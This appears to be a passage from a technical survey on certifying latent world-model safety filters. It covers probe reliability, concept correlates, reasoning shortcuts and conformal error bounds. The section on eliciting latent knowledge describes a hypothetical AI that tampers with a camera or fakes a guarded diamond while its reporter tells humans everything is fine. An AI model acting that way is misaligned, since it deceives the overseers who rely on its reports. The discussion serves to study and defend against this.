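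The guaranteed level is negative, so the theorem as stated allows violations up to a certain size. To rule them out, the designer must make the controller enforce the stricter barrier $\phi - (\sigma + \bar D)$ and check again that it can. If it can, $\phi$ never falls below $\bar D$ and $h$ never falls below zero. If $\sigma + \bar D$ exceeds the maximum value of $\phi$, there is no latent state in which the robot is allowed to operate.

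In the two-number system, the barrier value can be much higher than the true safety margin. Let $b = 1$, $\ell = 0.5$ and $c = 0$, with no control input, $x_1$ held at 0.5, and $x_2$ starting anywhere between $-0.5$ and 0.8. The barrier is $\phi(z) = 1 - z$, so its value stays at 0.5. With $a = 0.8$, the hidden number $x_2$ drifts towards $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ and so never exceeds 0.8. Relative to the reference $x_2 = 0$, the defect is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. The model is exact, so there is no model error to subtract, and the guaranteed margin is $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$. No better guarantee is possible, because a run that starts at $x_2 = 0.8$ has a true margin of 0.1 at the start.

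With weaker damping, true safety falls while the barrier value stays at 0.5. At $a = 0.5$, the hidden number settles at 1 and true safety falls to zero. At $a = 0.25$, the hidden number settles at 2 and true safety falls to $-0.5$, but nothing in the latent state distinguishes this case from the previous one.

Mootz and colleagues also bound the defect without examining each fiber. Suppose the hidden part starts within a distance $V_0$ of zero, contracts at rate $a$, and receives a push of at most $\kappa$ from the visible part. It then stays within $V_0 + \kappa/a$ of zero, so two states on the same fiber are at most twice that far apart. Multiplying that distance by the steepest slope of $h$ along the fiber gives a bound on the defect. In the example with $a = 0.8$, the bound is $0.5 \times 2 \times (0.8 + 0.625)$, or about 1.43, while the actual defect is 0.4. With only this bound, a designer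 could not treat a barrier reading of 0.5 as a guarantee of safety.

### An exact test for linear systems

For linear systems, one can check by calculation, before training a controller or a barrier, whether the latent state contains the safety information. The real system is $\dot x = Ax + Bu$, the latent state is $z = Cx$, and $w$ is the gradient of $h$, whose entries give how much each part of the state affects true safety. The test has three steps.

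The first step is to find every direction $d$ for which $Cd$, $CAd$, $CA^2d$ and so on are all zero. Changing the state in such a direction doesn't affect the present latent or any later one. The second step is to keep only the directions along which a small difference between two states grows over time. If $w \cdot d = 0$ for each of these, $h$ is safety-detectable. The encoder may be losing unstable quantities, but true safety doesn't depend on them.

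In the two-number system, $C = (1, 0)$ and $w = (-1, -\ell)$. If $c = 0$, the direction $d = (0, 1)$ is hidden. When $a$ is negative, differences along $d$ grow, and the test fails because $w \cdot d = -\ell$. When $a$ is positive, the differences shrink, so no direction remains after the second step and the test passes. If $c \neq 0$, then $CAd = c$, so $d$ isn't hidden.

Mootz and colleagues prove that, if the visible part of the state and the starting states are bounded, passing the test guarantees a finite defect for every choice of reference states. If the test fails, no continuous certificate exists, provided that the starting states include a small ball around one whose run does not become safer without limit. A more sophisticated controller doesn't help, because two states with the same latent history receive the same input, so their difference evolves as if there were no controller.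 The borderline case, $a = 0$, needs separate treatment because a constant push makes the hidden number grow steadily, although nothing is unstable in the usual sense.

The test is exact and takes little computation, but $A$ has to describe the real system, including the parts that the encoder drops. An engineer who can write down $A$ already has a hand-written model of the hidden quantity. This may be acceptable for a pan, since textbooks cover how metal gains and loses heat. But people use a learned world model for pedestrian behaviour because they lack such equations.

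### Estimating the defect of learned encoders

With learned encoders, Mootz and colleagues had to estimate the two margins from data. They returned to the cart and pole and trained small neural networks to compress the four numbers of its state into two. One variant learned to predict the latent's motion and to imitate an expert controller. The other also had a loss term that rewarded making the cart's position linearly readable from the latent, which amounts to training a probe together with the encoder. They trained each variant 30 times, with matching random seeds.

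For each encoder, they estimated the fiber defect in two ways and kept the larger estimate. The first method searched the recorded states for pairs with nearly the same latent but very different true safety. The second started from a recorded state and moved along the fiber in a direction that decreased $h$. They considered the bound usable if the calibrated barrier's highest score exceeded the sum of the two estimated margins.

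| | Without position term | With position term |
|---|---|---|
| Error in reading the cart's position (mean) | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Model error $\gamma$, mean (range) | 0.96 (0.23–2.27) | 1.29 (0.38–3.49) |
| Estimated fiber defect (median) | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Usable bound at $\alpha = 4$ | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The model errors of the usable and unusable encoders overlap, and their mean is somewhat higher for the usable ones, so prediction error could not be used to tell which encoders could support a proof. The estimated defects of the two groups do not overlap. In the worst pairs, an encoder without the position term gave nearly the same latent to a cart near the middle of the track and one about 1.5 m away, three quarters of the way to the edge.

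One column of the table has 29 encoders because the researchers excluded one whose controller drove the cart off the track. They had calibrated its barrier on the four of its five test runs that stayed on the track. In the fifth, true safety reached zero while the barrier value was still 0.26, which is the kind of false-safe reading the theory describes. The other 59 controllers all kept the cart on the track, so the split between 0 and 29 reflects only how much the theorem can guarantee about each group, not better control by one of them.

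The number of encoders with a usable bound also depends on the design constant $\alpha$, because the margin for model error is $L\gamma/\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 1, 2, 4 and 8, the bound was usable for 3, 19, 29 and 30 of the 30 encoders with the position term, and for none of the others at any setting. Once the defect is small, the margin for model error is larger than the defect. For the encoders with the position term, this margin averaged 0.345 at $\alpha = 4$, about ten times the median defect.

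Mootz and colleagues state that these figures are not certificates. They are estimates from samples of the true state, either method can give a value that is too high or too low, and a usable bound in this sense does not prove that $h \ge 0$. The encoders also had an easier task than those in a world model for robots. They received the physical state instead of images, and their training used true states, true velocities and an expert with full knowledge of the system. It is an open question whether the theory extends to encoders with a memory, such as Dreamer's.

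### Heat seen through an ordinary camera

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested the problem on a real robot using temperature, which colour cameras capture poorly. The robot's arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax got hotter than 72 °C. The researchers labelled a moment unsafe when the average brightness of the wax in an infrared image exceeded a threshold. They trained one world model on colour images alone and another on both colour and infrared images, and built a latent safety filter in each. The robot's ordinary controller left the pan on the hotplate, so only the filter could prevent overheating.

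The filter with infrared lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the filter with only colour images lifted it in 3 of 20 (15%).

To find out in advance whether a sensor reveals enough, Kim and colleagues propose an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which an observation $X$ reduces uncertainty about the safety label $Y$:

$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

$H(Y)$, the entropy of the label, measures how uncertain the label is before anyone looks at the image, and $H(Y \mid X)$ measures the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Computing $H(Y \mid X)$ exactly would require the true probability of "unsafe" for every image. The researchers instead train a linear probe on the encoder's output to estimate this probability, rescale its confidence on separate data, and compute its average log loss on a third set. No probe can have a lower expected log loss than the true $H(Y \mid X)$, so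 subtracting the loss from $H(Y)$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information, apart from sampling error. Dividing by $H(Y)$ puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

Plain accuracy overstates a probe's performance when most cases are safe. If one moment in ten is unsafe, a probe that always answers "safe" is right 90% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe cases, is 0.5, the same as guessing by coin flip. A probe that gives every image the same 10% chance of being unsafe has a log loss equal to $H(Y)$, so its estimated mutual information is zero.

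| Task and input | Normalised mutual information | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Wax, infrared | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Wax, both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| Rice, colour | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Rice, touch | 0.221 | 0.838 | 0.687 |
| Rice, both | 0.968 | 0.995 | 0.988 |

The other two columns show that the accuracy of 0.870 for wax in colour images is misleadingly high. Balanced accuracy already reveals most of the problem, so there is more reason to prefer the new measure to plain accuracy than to balanced accuracy.

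As evidence for a safety argument, the measure has two weaknesses. A low value may mean only that a linear probe was too simple to extract the information. The measure is also an average, so rare merged states barely lower it. Suppose 10% of pans are overheated, and the encoder separates them all from the cool ones except for 1% of the overheated pans, which get the same latent as the cool ones. The normalised mutual information is then about 0.98, higher than any value in the wax experiment. But the fiber of the cool pans still contains an overheated one, so the probe premise is false.

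The colour-only filter failed mainly by raising false alarms rather than by taking hot wax for cool. When the world model predicted 16 steps ahead, it wrongly predicted "unsafe" in 14.9% of cases and wrongly predicted "safe" in 1.8%. In one example, it predicted that lifting the pan would overheat the wax. The filter learned from such predictions to avoid lifting the pan, the one action that would have helped. These false alarms were dangerous because the pan was already on the hotplate, so doing nothing was unsafe. In tasks where stopping the robot is safe, false alarms are mostly a nuisance.

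### Infrared images during training only

Kim and colleagues then repaired the filter without giving the robot an infrared camera at deployment. The new world model's encoder receives only colour images, but during training its decoder has to rebuild both the colour and infrared images, so the latent state must carry whatever the model can infer about heat. With this filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

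The mutual information for a single image was 0.15, about as low as before, because training cannot add information that the camera did not record. The latent did improve. In this design it also depends on earlier images and actions, and after five steps of history the classifier's F1 score was 0.95, compared with 0.92 for the colour-only model and above 0.99 for the model with infrared input. The history presumably helps because wax that has been on the plate longer is hotter. An engineer should therefore test the latent that the probe will read, since two pans can look alike in a single image and still have different latents. Testing the image alone would have led the engineer to reject a filter that worked.

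The repair was only partial, because the new filter had learned that lifting was the safe action but couldn't reliably detect when the wax was approaching the limit. It intervened over a wide range of temperatures, usually too early, whereas the filter with an infrared camera intervened just before the limit. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, 2025) also reports safer behaviour from a world model that has extra information during training but not in use.

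The rice rows in the table come from a second experiment, in which a robot had to tilt an opaque bottle, either full of rice or empty, without spilling any. A colour image shows a spill clearly once it has happened, so the mutual information is high, but full and empty bottles look the same beforehand. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the motions that then caused a spill. With a touch sensor in the gripper, it made this mistake for only one motion.

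In the terms of the transfer bound, the full and the empty bottle share a fiber. Both are safe before the pour, so the fiber defect is zero if $h$ only records spills. The missing information shows up instead as model error, because the next latent depends on something that the present one doesn't contain. A mutual-information test on the current label can't detect this error. Mootz and colleagues make the related criticism that an information measure leaves out how the missing quantity changes over time, which determines whether its absence requires a finite margin or makes a certificate impossible.

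### What the check demands

Every method here requires knowing the true state, or at least whether it is safe, which is what the probe was supposed to tell us. Computing a fiber defect requires knowing $h$ for many states that share a latent, and calibrating the barrier requires knowing $h$ at a reference state on every fiber. Even the mutual-information estimate requires a correct label for each image, and in the wax experiment those labels came from the infrared camera that the colour-only robot lacked.

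The demand is less circular than it sounds, because a manufacturer can put thermometers in a few hundred test pans in the laboratory, then sell robots that use the probe in the kitchen without them. But it can't measure every reachable pan. If two recorded pans have the same latent state but very different temperatures, the encoder is unfit. Finding no such pair among the recorded pans doesn't rule out a pair that includes an unrecorded one. Ruling that out requires an argument about all reachable states, such as the contraction bound or the linear test, and those arguments require equations for the same quantity that the encoder may have lost.

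Even laboratory data are often less detailed than this. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian instead measure how much safe and unsafe cases overlap in the latent state because, they point out, robot developers usually have only logged actions labeled by whether each turned out safe. Human labels for a concept like "pedestrian" are similarly limited to the sign of $h$, without its magnitude. An engineer can use them to look for fibers that contain both kinds of case, but cannot compute how large a margin would cover those fibers. Even where the labels separate cleanly in the latent state, the probe may have learned to track a correlate of the concept, such as smoke instead of heat.

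## Checking that the probe reads the concept and not a correlate

### How a correlate gets into the weights

Suppose the latent does contain the pan's heat, in a coordinate $u$, and smoke, in a coordinate $v$, where positive values mean a cool pan and clear air. An engineer has labelled 100 pans, half of them too hot. In 98 of them heat and smoke agree: the cool pans lie at $(u, v) = (1, 1)$ and the hot ones at $(-1, -1)$. The two exceptions are a very hot steel pan that doesn't smoke, at $(-3, 1)$, and a cold pan in smoke from the next hob, at $(3, -1)$.

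The probe $p = u$ classifies all 100 pans correctly, so adding smoke cannot improve its accuracy. But common training methods also widen the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. The margin of $p = u$ is 1. The probe $p = u + v$ scores every pan 2 or $-2$, including the two exceptions, and its weight vector has length $\sqrt{2}$, so its margin is $2/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. No linear probe has a wider margin on these pans, so maximizing the margin splits the weight evenly between heat and smoke.

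An ordinary overheated pan that doesn't smoke might be at $(-0.8, 1)$. The first probe scores it $-0.8$ and raises the alarm. The second scores it 0.2, which is above the threshold of 0 and therefore a false-safe reading. It makes the same error on every other smokeless pan with $u$ between $-1$ and 0. More test pans from the same source would rarely reveal this error, because smokeless hot pans are rare there and the one in the sample is far past the limit.

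Exceptions close to the limit help much more. If the two odd pans lay at $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, the probe $u + v$ would score both at 0, and $p = u$ would have the widest margin. Even then, ordinary training approaches $p = u$ only slowly. With the logistic loss, a common training objective, the heat weight keeps growing while the smoke weight levels off near 1.95. If training stops at a heat weight of 5, the smoke weight is still about 2, and the probe still labels smokeless pans with $u$ between $-0.4$ and 0 "safe".

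Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove a general version of this. They assume a frozen encoder whose latent divides cleanly into coordinates $z_p$, which depend on the concept, and coordinates $z_m$, which don't. The latent is centred at zero, and $z_p$ alone separates the labels perfectly with a linear boundary. Their last condition concerns the examples nearest to the boundary of the clean probe, the one that uses only $z_p$. If $z_m$ also separates the labels of those few examples, then training for the widest margin produces

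$$p(z) = w_p \cdot z_p + w_m \cdot z_m, \qquad w_m \neq 0.$$

The proof adds a small weight on $z_m$ to the clean probe. This moves all the nearest examples further from the boundary, and the other examples are far enough away that the change doesn't bring them within the old margin, so the margin grows.

Most of these assumptions favour the probe, since a real latent is unlikely to keep heat and smoke in separate coordinates. The assumption about training is also fairly mild, because under some conditions training with the logistic loss approaches the widest-margin solution if it runs long enough. But the lemma shows only that $w_m$ isn't zero, so the size of the weight and the number of false-safe readings it causes still have to be measured.

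Kumar and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy on the examples in which concept and correlate disagree, and comparing it with the accuracy of a clean probe on the same examples:

$$\psi = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of the probe}}{\text{accuracy of a clean probe}}\,\right|$$

They approximate the clean probe by training on data in which the correlate never varies, here only smokeless pans. If the ordinary probe is right on 60% of the pans where smoke and heat don't coincide and the clean one is right on 96%, then $\psi$ is 0.375. For a safety argument, it would be better to report results on smokeless hot pans separately, since an error on a smoky cool pan is only a false alarm. Either way, the engineer has to think of smoke as a possible correlate and then find such pans.

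### Control tasks

A probe with many adjustable weights can also score well by memorising its examples. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the internal activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, kept it the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

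| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network is hardly more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it learns arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, which is a good reason to keep a probe small.

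High selectivity makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for a probe's accuracy, but it doesn't show which regular feature the probe has found. Smoke is as regular a feature of the latent as heat, so a small probe that reads only smoke would also be highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", which is too strong a conclusion when the question is whether the probe reads a correlate.

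Low selectivity is also hard to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe built from prompts scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, although other tests in the paper suggested it was the most selective probe. *Probing via Prompting* argues that the control task is based on a wrong assumption, that only the probe can supply the random labels. Each word always has the same label, so a representation that preserves the word's identity already contains most of what the probe needs.

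A control task can test for a particular correlate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states of a language model restore a correct answer when researchers copy them into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only useful clue. All 50 real probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure.

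For the pans, the engineer would shuffle the labels among the smoking pans and, separately, among the smokeless ones. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only that smoking pans are usually hot. In the example with 100 pans, it would be right about 98% of the time, while the split probe $p = u + v$ is right every time. The test checks only whether a probe reads anything besides smoke, so the split probe passes even though half its weight is on smoke.

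Researchers have begun to use such baselines on learned world models too. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) compares each probe's error, in degrees or centimetres, with that of a control trained on shuffled targets. The control has no access to any world model, so a probe that beats it shows that the latent carries information about the quantity or something correlated with it.

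### What a stable probe has shown

Probes sometimes change a good deal from one training run to the next, and stability is easier to check than meaning. Huang (2025), in *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry*, proposes a criterion that an engineer can compute before deployment. It uses the matrix

$$\Gamma = \mathbb{E}\big[z z^{\top}\big],$$

whose eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ measure how strongly the latents extend in each of the matrix's principal directions. The engineer keeps the top $k$ directions and computes the gap $\lambda_k - \lambda_{k+1}$. The estimation error $\Delta$ is the size of the difference between $\Gamma$ and its estimate from the sample. In practice, half the difference between the estimates from two halves of the data stands in for it. The probe passes if $\Delta$ is smaller than the gap.

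The reasoning rests on a classical matrix theorem that bounds the angle $\Theta$ between the estimated and true directions by $\sin\Theta \le \Delta/\text{gap}$. A small angle changes few of the probe's readings if few examples lie close to the boundary. The criterion is lenient, though, because it accepts $\Delta/\text{gap} = 0.9$, which allows an angle of up to 64 degrees. Huang tested the criterion only on synthetic data, with samples of 100 to 1,000.

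$\Gamma$ also contains no labels, which matters more for a safety argument. If the engineer relabelled the pans by smoke, or at random, the matrix and its gap would not change. (An appendix to the work defines the matrix differently, but the recipe for neural networks uses this version.) In the pan example the eigenvalues are about 2.00 and 0.16. With $k = 1$ the gap is 1.85, so a modest sample is enough to pass. The one direction kept is $(1, 0.92)$, an almost equal mixture of heat and smoke, and the discarded direction distinguishes them. The resulting probe is stable but still gives the smokeless pan at $(-0.8, 1)$ a false-safe reading.

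Agreement between two probes has a similar weakness. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, compare the weight vectors $w$ and $w'$ of two probes by

$$\frac{w^{\top} \Sigma\, w'}{\sqrt{w^{\top} \Sigma\, w}\,\sqrt{w'^{\top} \Sigma\, w'}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the data. A pure heat probe and a pure smoke probe have perpendicular weights, but on the 100 pans their similarity is 0.85. On pans whose smoke is unrelated to their heat it would be 0. In tests on language models, the similarity between a probe and one trained on a new dataset predicted the first probe's performance there very well ($R^2$ above 0.93 in every condition). The calculation needs labelled data from the new setting, which is what the engineer usually lacks.

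### Altering the latent

None of these tests looks at what the world model does with the direction that the probe reads. An intervention test changes the latent along that direction and observes the predictions. To give a latent the new score $t$, the engineer replaces $z$ by

$$z' = z - \big(p(z) - t\big)\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

and runs the latent dynamics from $z'$. If the model now predicts what it would predict for a hot pan, the direction has a causal effect on its predictions. That is more than accuracy can show.

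But the split probe passes this test too. With $p = u + v$ and $t = -2$, the formula moves a cool pan from $(1, 1)$ to $(-1, -1)$, where the hot smoking pans are. Even a probe that reads only smoke would make the model predict smoky images. To separate heat from smoke, the engineer has to check a prediction that depends on heat but not smoke, such as whether butter dropped into the pan will melt.

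A related problem affects amnesic probing, in which researchers remove the probe's direction from the representation and conclude that a classifier used the concept if its accuracy falls. When Kumar and colleagues applied this removal to classifiers they had trained not to use the concept, accuracy still fell, in some cases to chance. This happens with the pans because removing the direction $(1, 1)$ sends both $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ to the origin, so a smoke detector that never used heat stops working on 98 of the 100 pans.

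A probe can fail an intervention test and still satisfy the probe premise. The premise is about latents encoded from real observations, and a probe can be right about all of those even if the dynamics don't use the direction it reads. The failure would matter a great deal for imagined latents. If changing a pan's heat in the latent changes nothing later, the model predicts the same future score for a pan that starts hot and one that starts cool.

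There is some evidence that probes can read directions that the model doesn't use. Earlier researchers who studied models trained on Othello had argued that board probes are causally connected to the moves a model predicts. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested this on 24 chess models trained on move sequences, using a linear probe to read the contents of all 64 squares. In one of their attacks, an opponent always plays the legal move that makes the probe's reading of the board least accurate. If the model used the board state that the probe reads, it should start making illegal moves. For all 12 models trained on random games, the attack caused illegal moves less often than playing random legal moves did. They conclude that the extracted board states have no causal role in predicting the next move in most of their models.

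### Accurate probes in poor models

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. The models predicted a legal turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. Their internal states also appeared to encode the taxi's current location, which is what a probe would look for.

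The researchers then tested whether the models had a coherent map. A model with such a map should allow the same continuations after any two routes that end at the same corner, and at least one different continuation after routes that end at different corners. The models did badly on these tests. A street map reconstructed from their outputs contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets, and the models' route planning broke down when the researchers added detours.

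Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to show how a model can predict well without representing the state of the board. Players drop discs into seven columns of 1,000 rows until the board is full. A model that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states because a column is rarely full.

These were small models trained on a single kind of data, so the result is weak evidence about what larger ones can learn. The newer chess experiments suggest that the gap is not limited to street maps. Balogh and Jelasity found that none of their 24 models was sound, meaning each could be led into an illegal move. One model, trained on 10 million random games, erred in 17% of attempts when it chose both players' moves and in 97% against an opponent that searched for its mistakes. Training the board probe together with the model, as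 Nakamura and colleagues did in their robot simulations, did not lower the error rate against that opponent, which was 98%.

In world models for robots, probe scores can also fail to distinguish useful models from less useful ones. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares four versions of a model on a simulated pushing task. Linear probes recover the physical state about equally well from all four, with $R^2$ of 0.89 or 0.90, but planning succeeds anywhere from 49% to 93% of the time, depending on the version. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) offers one possible reason. $R^2$ can be high whether the quantity dominates the representation or is one of many features and accounts for only a small share of the variation.

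In the safety argument, evidence for the probe premise therefore doesn't support the assumption about the world model. A location probe may be right at every corner the taxi has visited even if the model represents the next turn as leading to the wrong place.

### Wrong concepts that satisfy every rule

The specification may not expose a misread concept, even though the concepts have to fit together in its rules. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies predictors that combine a neural network, which extracts concepts, with a set of logical rules. It analyses reasoning shortcuts, in which such a predictor gives accurate answers through concepts that have the wrong meaning.

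A later overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, uses a car with the rule

$$\text{pedestrian} \lor \text{red light} \iff \text{stop}.$$

The training data include images and correct decisions, but no labels for the concepts. If the rule is to stop for both red lights and pedestrians, a network that outputs "red light" for pedestrians and "pedestrian" for red lights still obeys the rule and makes every decision correctly. More data of this kind won't help, even if it covers all combinations. In general, whenever the rules assign the same answer to two different sets of concepts, perfect accuracy on infinitely many examples doesn't determine what the concepts mean.

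*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces the problem to symmetries in the rules. Here, swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" leaves the rule unchanged. Addition has similar symmetries. A network trained only on $4 + 5 = 9$ and $3 + 2 = 5$ could just as well learn to read the four added digits as 3, 6, 1 and 4, which give the same sums.

Someone then puts the same network into an ambulance, with a new rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency unless a pedestrian is in the road. The network classifies a person as a red light, and the ambulance drives on. A verifier can still correctly prove that the ambulance never proceeds while "pedestrian" is true, because "pedestrian" in the proof refers to traffic lights. Marconato and colleagues point out that this problem affects the kind of verification that Xie and colleagues proposed, where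 a trained network supplies the meaning of each concept.

A concept probe is better protected because it has labels for the concept itself, so a complete swap of two concepts would show up at once. The protection is lost if the labels are coarser than the specification. Suppose the kitchen data are labelled only "unsafe", which covers both an overheated pan and an arm too close to the block. The data then do not determine which of two internal signals stands for which danger. This is harmless until someone replaces the block with soft foam and drops the rule about the arm. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) also discusses limits of labelling as a remedy, and a probe trained on labels can still put half its weight on a correlate such as smoke.

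### Two reporters trained on the same labels

Labels can also fit more than one concept. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI system that guards a diamond. A predictor forecasts what a camera will show after a sequence of actions, and the system searches for actions whose forecast looks good. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The researchers therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on simple cases where they are confident of the answer.

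Two quite different reporters could do well in this training. The direct translator converts what the predictor has inferred about the room into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the predicted video would believe. As long as the labellers are right, both give the same answers on the training cases and so have the same training loss. If the labellers make a mistake, the human simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces the mistake.

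If the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, the direct translator answers "no" when asked whether the diamond is there, and the human simulator answers "yes". The system searches for plans that get good answers, so if a human simulator gives the answers, the system may well find plans that lead to this case, even if they are rare among ordinary plans.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* describes the aim for probes as finding patterns in a model's activations that point to the truth even when its output is false. In a world model, a probe that reads the pan's appearance rather than its heat is the counterpart of the human simulator. There is some reason to expect such a probe, because training makes the latent good at reconstructing images. The latent therefore has to contain the pan's appearance, but it needs to contain the pan's heat only as far as the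 heat affects the images.

Labels from a thermometer help because they don't depend on anyone's impression of the pan. The probe's target is then what the thermometer would show, which differs from the pan's temperature only if the thermometer is faulty or loose. Christiano and colleagues accept that more sensors are useful, but they want a method that works in the worst case, and a capable enough planner might fool all the sensors at once. A robot that boils pasta is far from that worst case, but an AI system that plans in ways people can't follow is closer to it.

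Adding a term to the training objective that favours the direct translator has proved difficult. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers respond more to changes in the predictor's state, since a human simulator uses only the video and the actions. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a human would consider possible. Its answers vary with the state but contain none of the predictor's inferences about the diamond. This reporter would also pass an intervention test that checked only whether the answers changed. Cases in which appearance and reality differ would distinguish it from the direct translator, but only if somebody can label those cases.

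## Bounding the probe's error rate on held-out data

An engineer can count a probe's errors on test cases without knowing whether it tracks heat, smoke or a mixture of both. If the test cases come from the same source as the cases in use, the count gives a bound on the rate $\delta$ of false-safe readings. Computing the bound doesn't require a formula for what an overheated pan looks like, so it is possible despite the perception gap. But the bound only limits the error rate over many pans, so it doesn't establish the probe premise, which was about every pan.

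### A test run without errors

Suppose the probe reads "safe" on an overheated pan with some unknown probability $r$, and an engineer tests it on $n$ independently chosen overheated pans. The chance that it gets all of them right is $(1-r)^n$. After a clean run, the engineer can rule out any $r$ that would have produced such a run less than 5% of the time. The limit follows from

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05, \qquad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

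With 3,000 clean trials the limit is 0.1%. A single false-safe reading among the 3,000 raises it to about 0.16%.

The 95% confidence means that a probe with an error rate above 0.1% would pass the test less than one time in twenty. This differs from a 95% probability that this particular probe's error rate is at most 0.1%. A team that tests twenty bad probes can expect about one of them to pass.

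Only overheated pans count as trials here. If one pan in ten is overheated, a test on 3,000 pans contains 300 trials and the limit is 1%. The trials must also be independent, and 3,000 frames from a film of one pan are much closer to one trial than to 3,000.

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) uses the same arithmetic to limit false alarms from probes that monitor language-model agents. Certifying a rate of 5% at 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent cases, but one of the benchmarks had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold. Even with no errors on 23 cases, the error rate could still be as high as 12% at that confidence level, so Gao's procedure could not certify a 10% limit and set no threshold.

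### Choosing a threshold from held-out hazards

A clean run tests a threshold that somebody has already chosen. Conformal calibration uses the data to choose the threshold, and it allows for some misses. The data are hazards, which can be unsafe states or proposed actions that lead to a violation. It is convenient to use a danger score $s$ that is higher for more dangerous cases. For a probe whose score $p$ rises with safety, we can take $s = -p$. The procedure has four steps:

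1. Fix the encoder and the score before looking at the calibration data.
2. Collect $n$ held-out hazards and compute the danger score of each.
3. Compute $k = \lfloor \delta(n+1) \rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down, and let $\tau$ be the $k$-th smallest of the scores.
4. In use, refuse every case whose score is at or above $\tau$.

The filter accepts only cases with low scores, so it misses the hazards that look least dangerous. Now a new hazard arrives and joins the $n$ old ones. If the $n+1$ scores are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. The filter accepts it only if its score is below $\tau$, which puts it among the $k$ lowest. Therefore

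$$P(\text{the filter accepts a new hazard}) \;\le\; \frac{k}{n+1} \;\le\; \delta.$$

In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) calls the general form of this result "almost obvious". The argument uses only the ranking, so the bound holds for any score, including a useless one.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian calibrated their filters for a simulated maze using 598 hazards and $\delta = 0.02$. The product $0.02 \times 599 = 11.98$ rounds down to $k = 11$, so the threshold is the 11th smallest score. The chance of accepting a new hazard is therefore at most $11/599$, or 1.84%. With one more hazard, $k$ would have been 12 and the bound exactly 2%.

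If $\delta(n+1)$ is below 1, then $k = 0$ and there is no threshold to take. A level $\delta$ therefore needs at least

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\delta} - 1$$

labelled hazards. That is 49 for a level of 2% and 999 for 0.1%, and one in a million needs 999,999. At the minimum, $k = 1$, so the whole filter depends on the one hazard with the lowest score.

The bound also averages over the random choice of calibration hazards, but an engineer has only one calibration set. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), which calibrates a low-compute substitute for a robustness certificate in a similar way, notes that the error rate for a fixed calibration set can exceed the chosen level. Vovk's exact formula, which uses the binomial distribution, gives the size of the excess. With the maze numbers, one calibration set in twenty would leave a true miss rate above about 2.8%. To be 95% confident that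 the true miss rate is at most 2%, the engineer would have to use the 7th smallest score instead of the 11th. For a miss rate of at most one in a million at the same confidence, the requirement rises to about three million hazards, in line with the $3/n$ rule.

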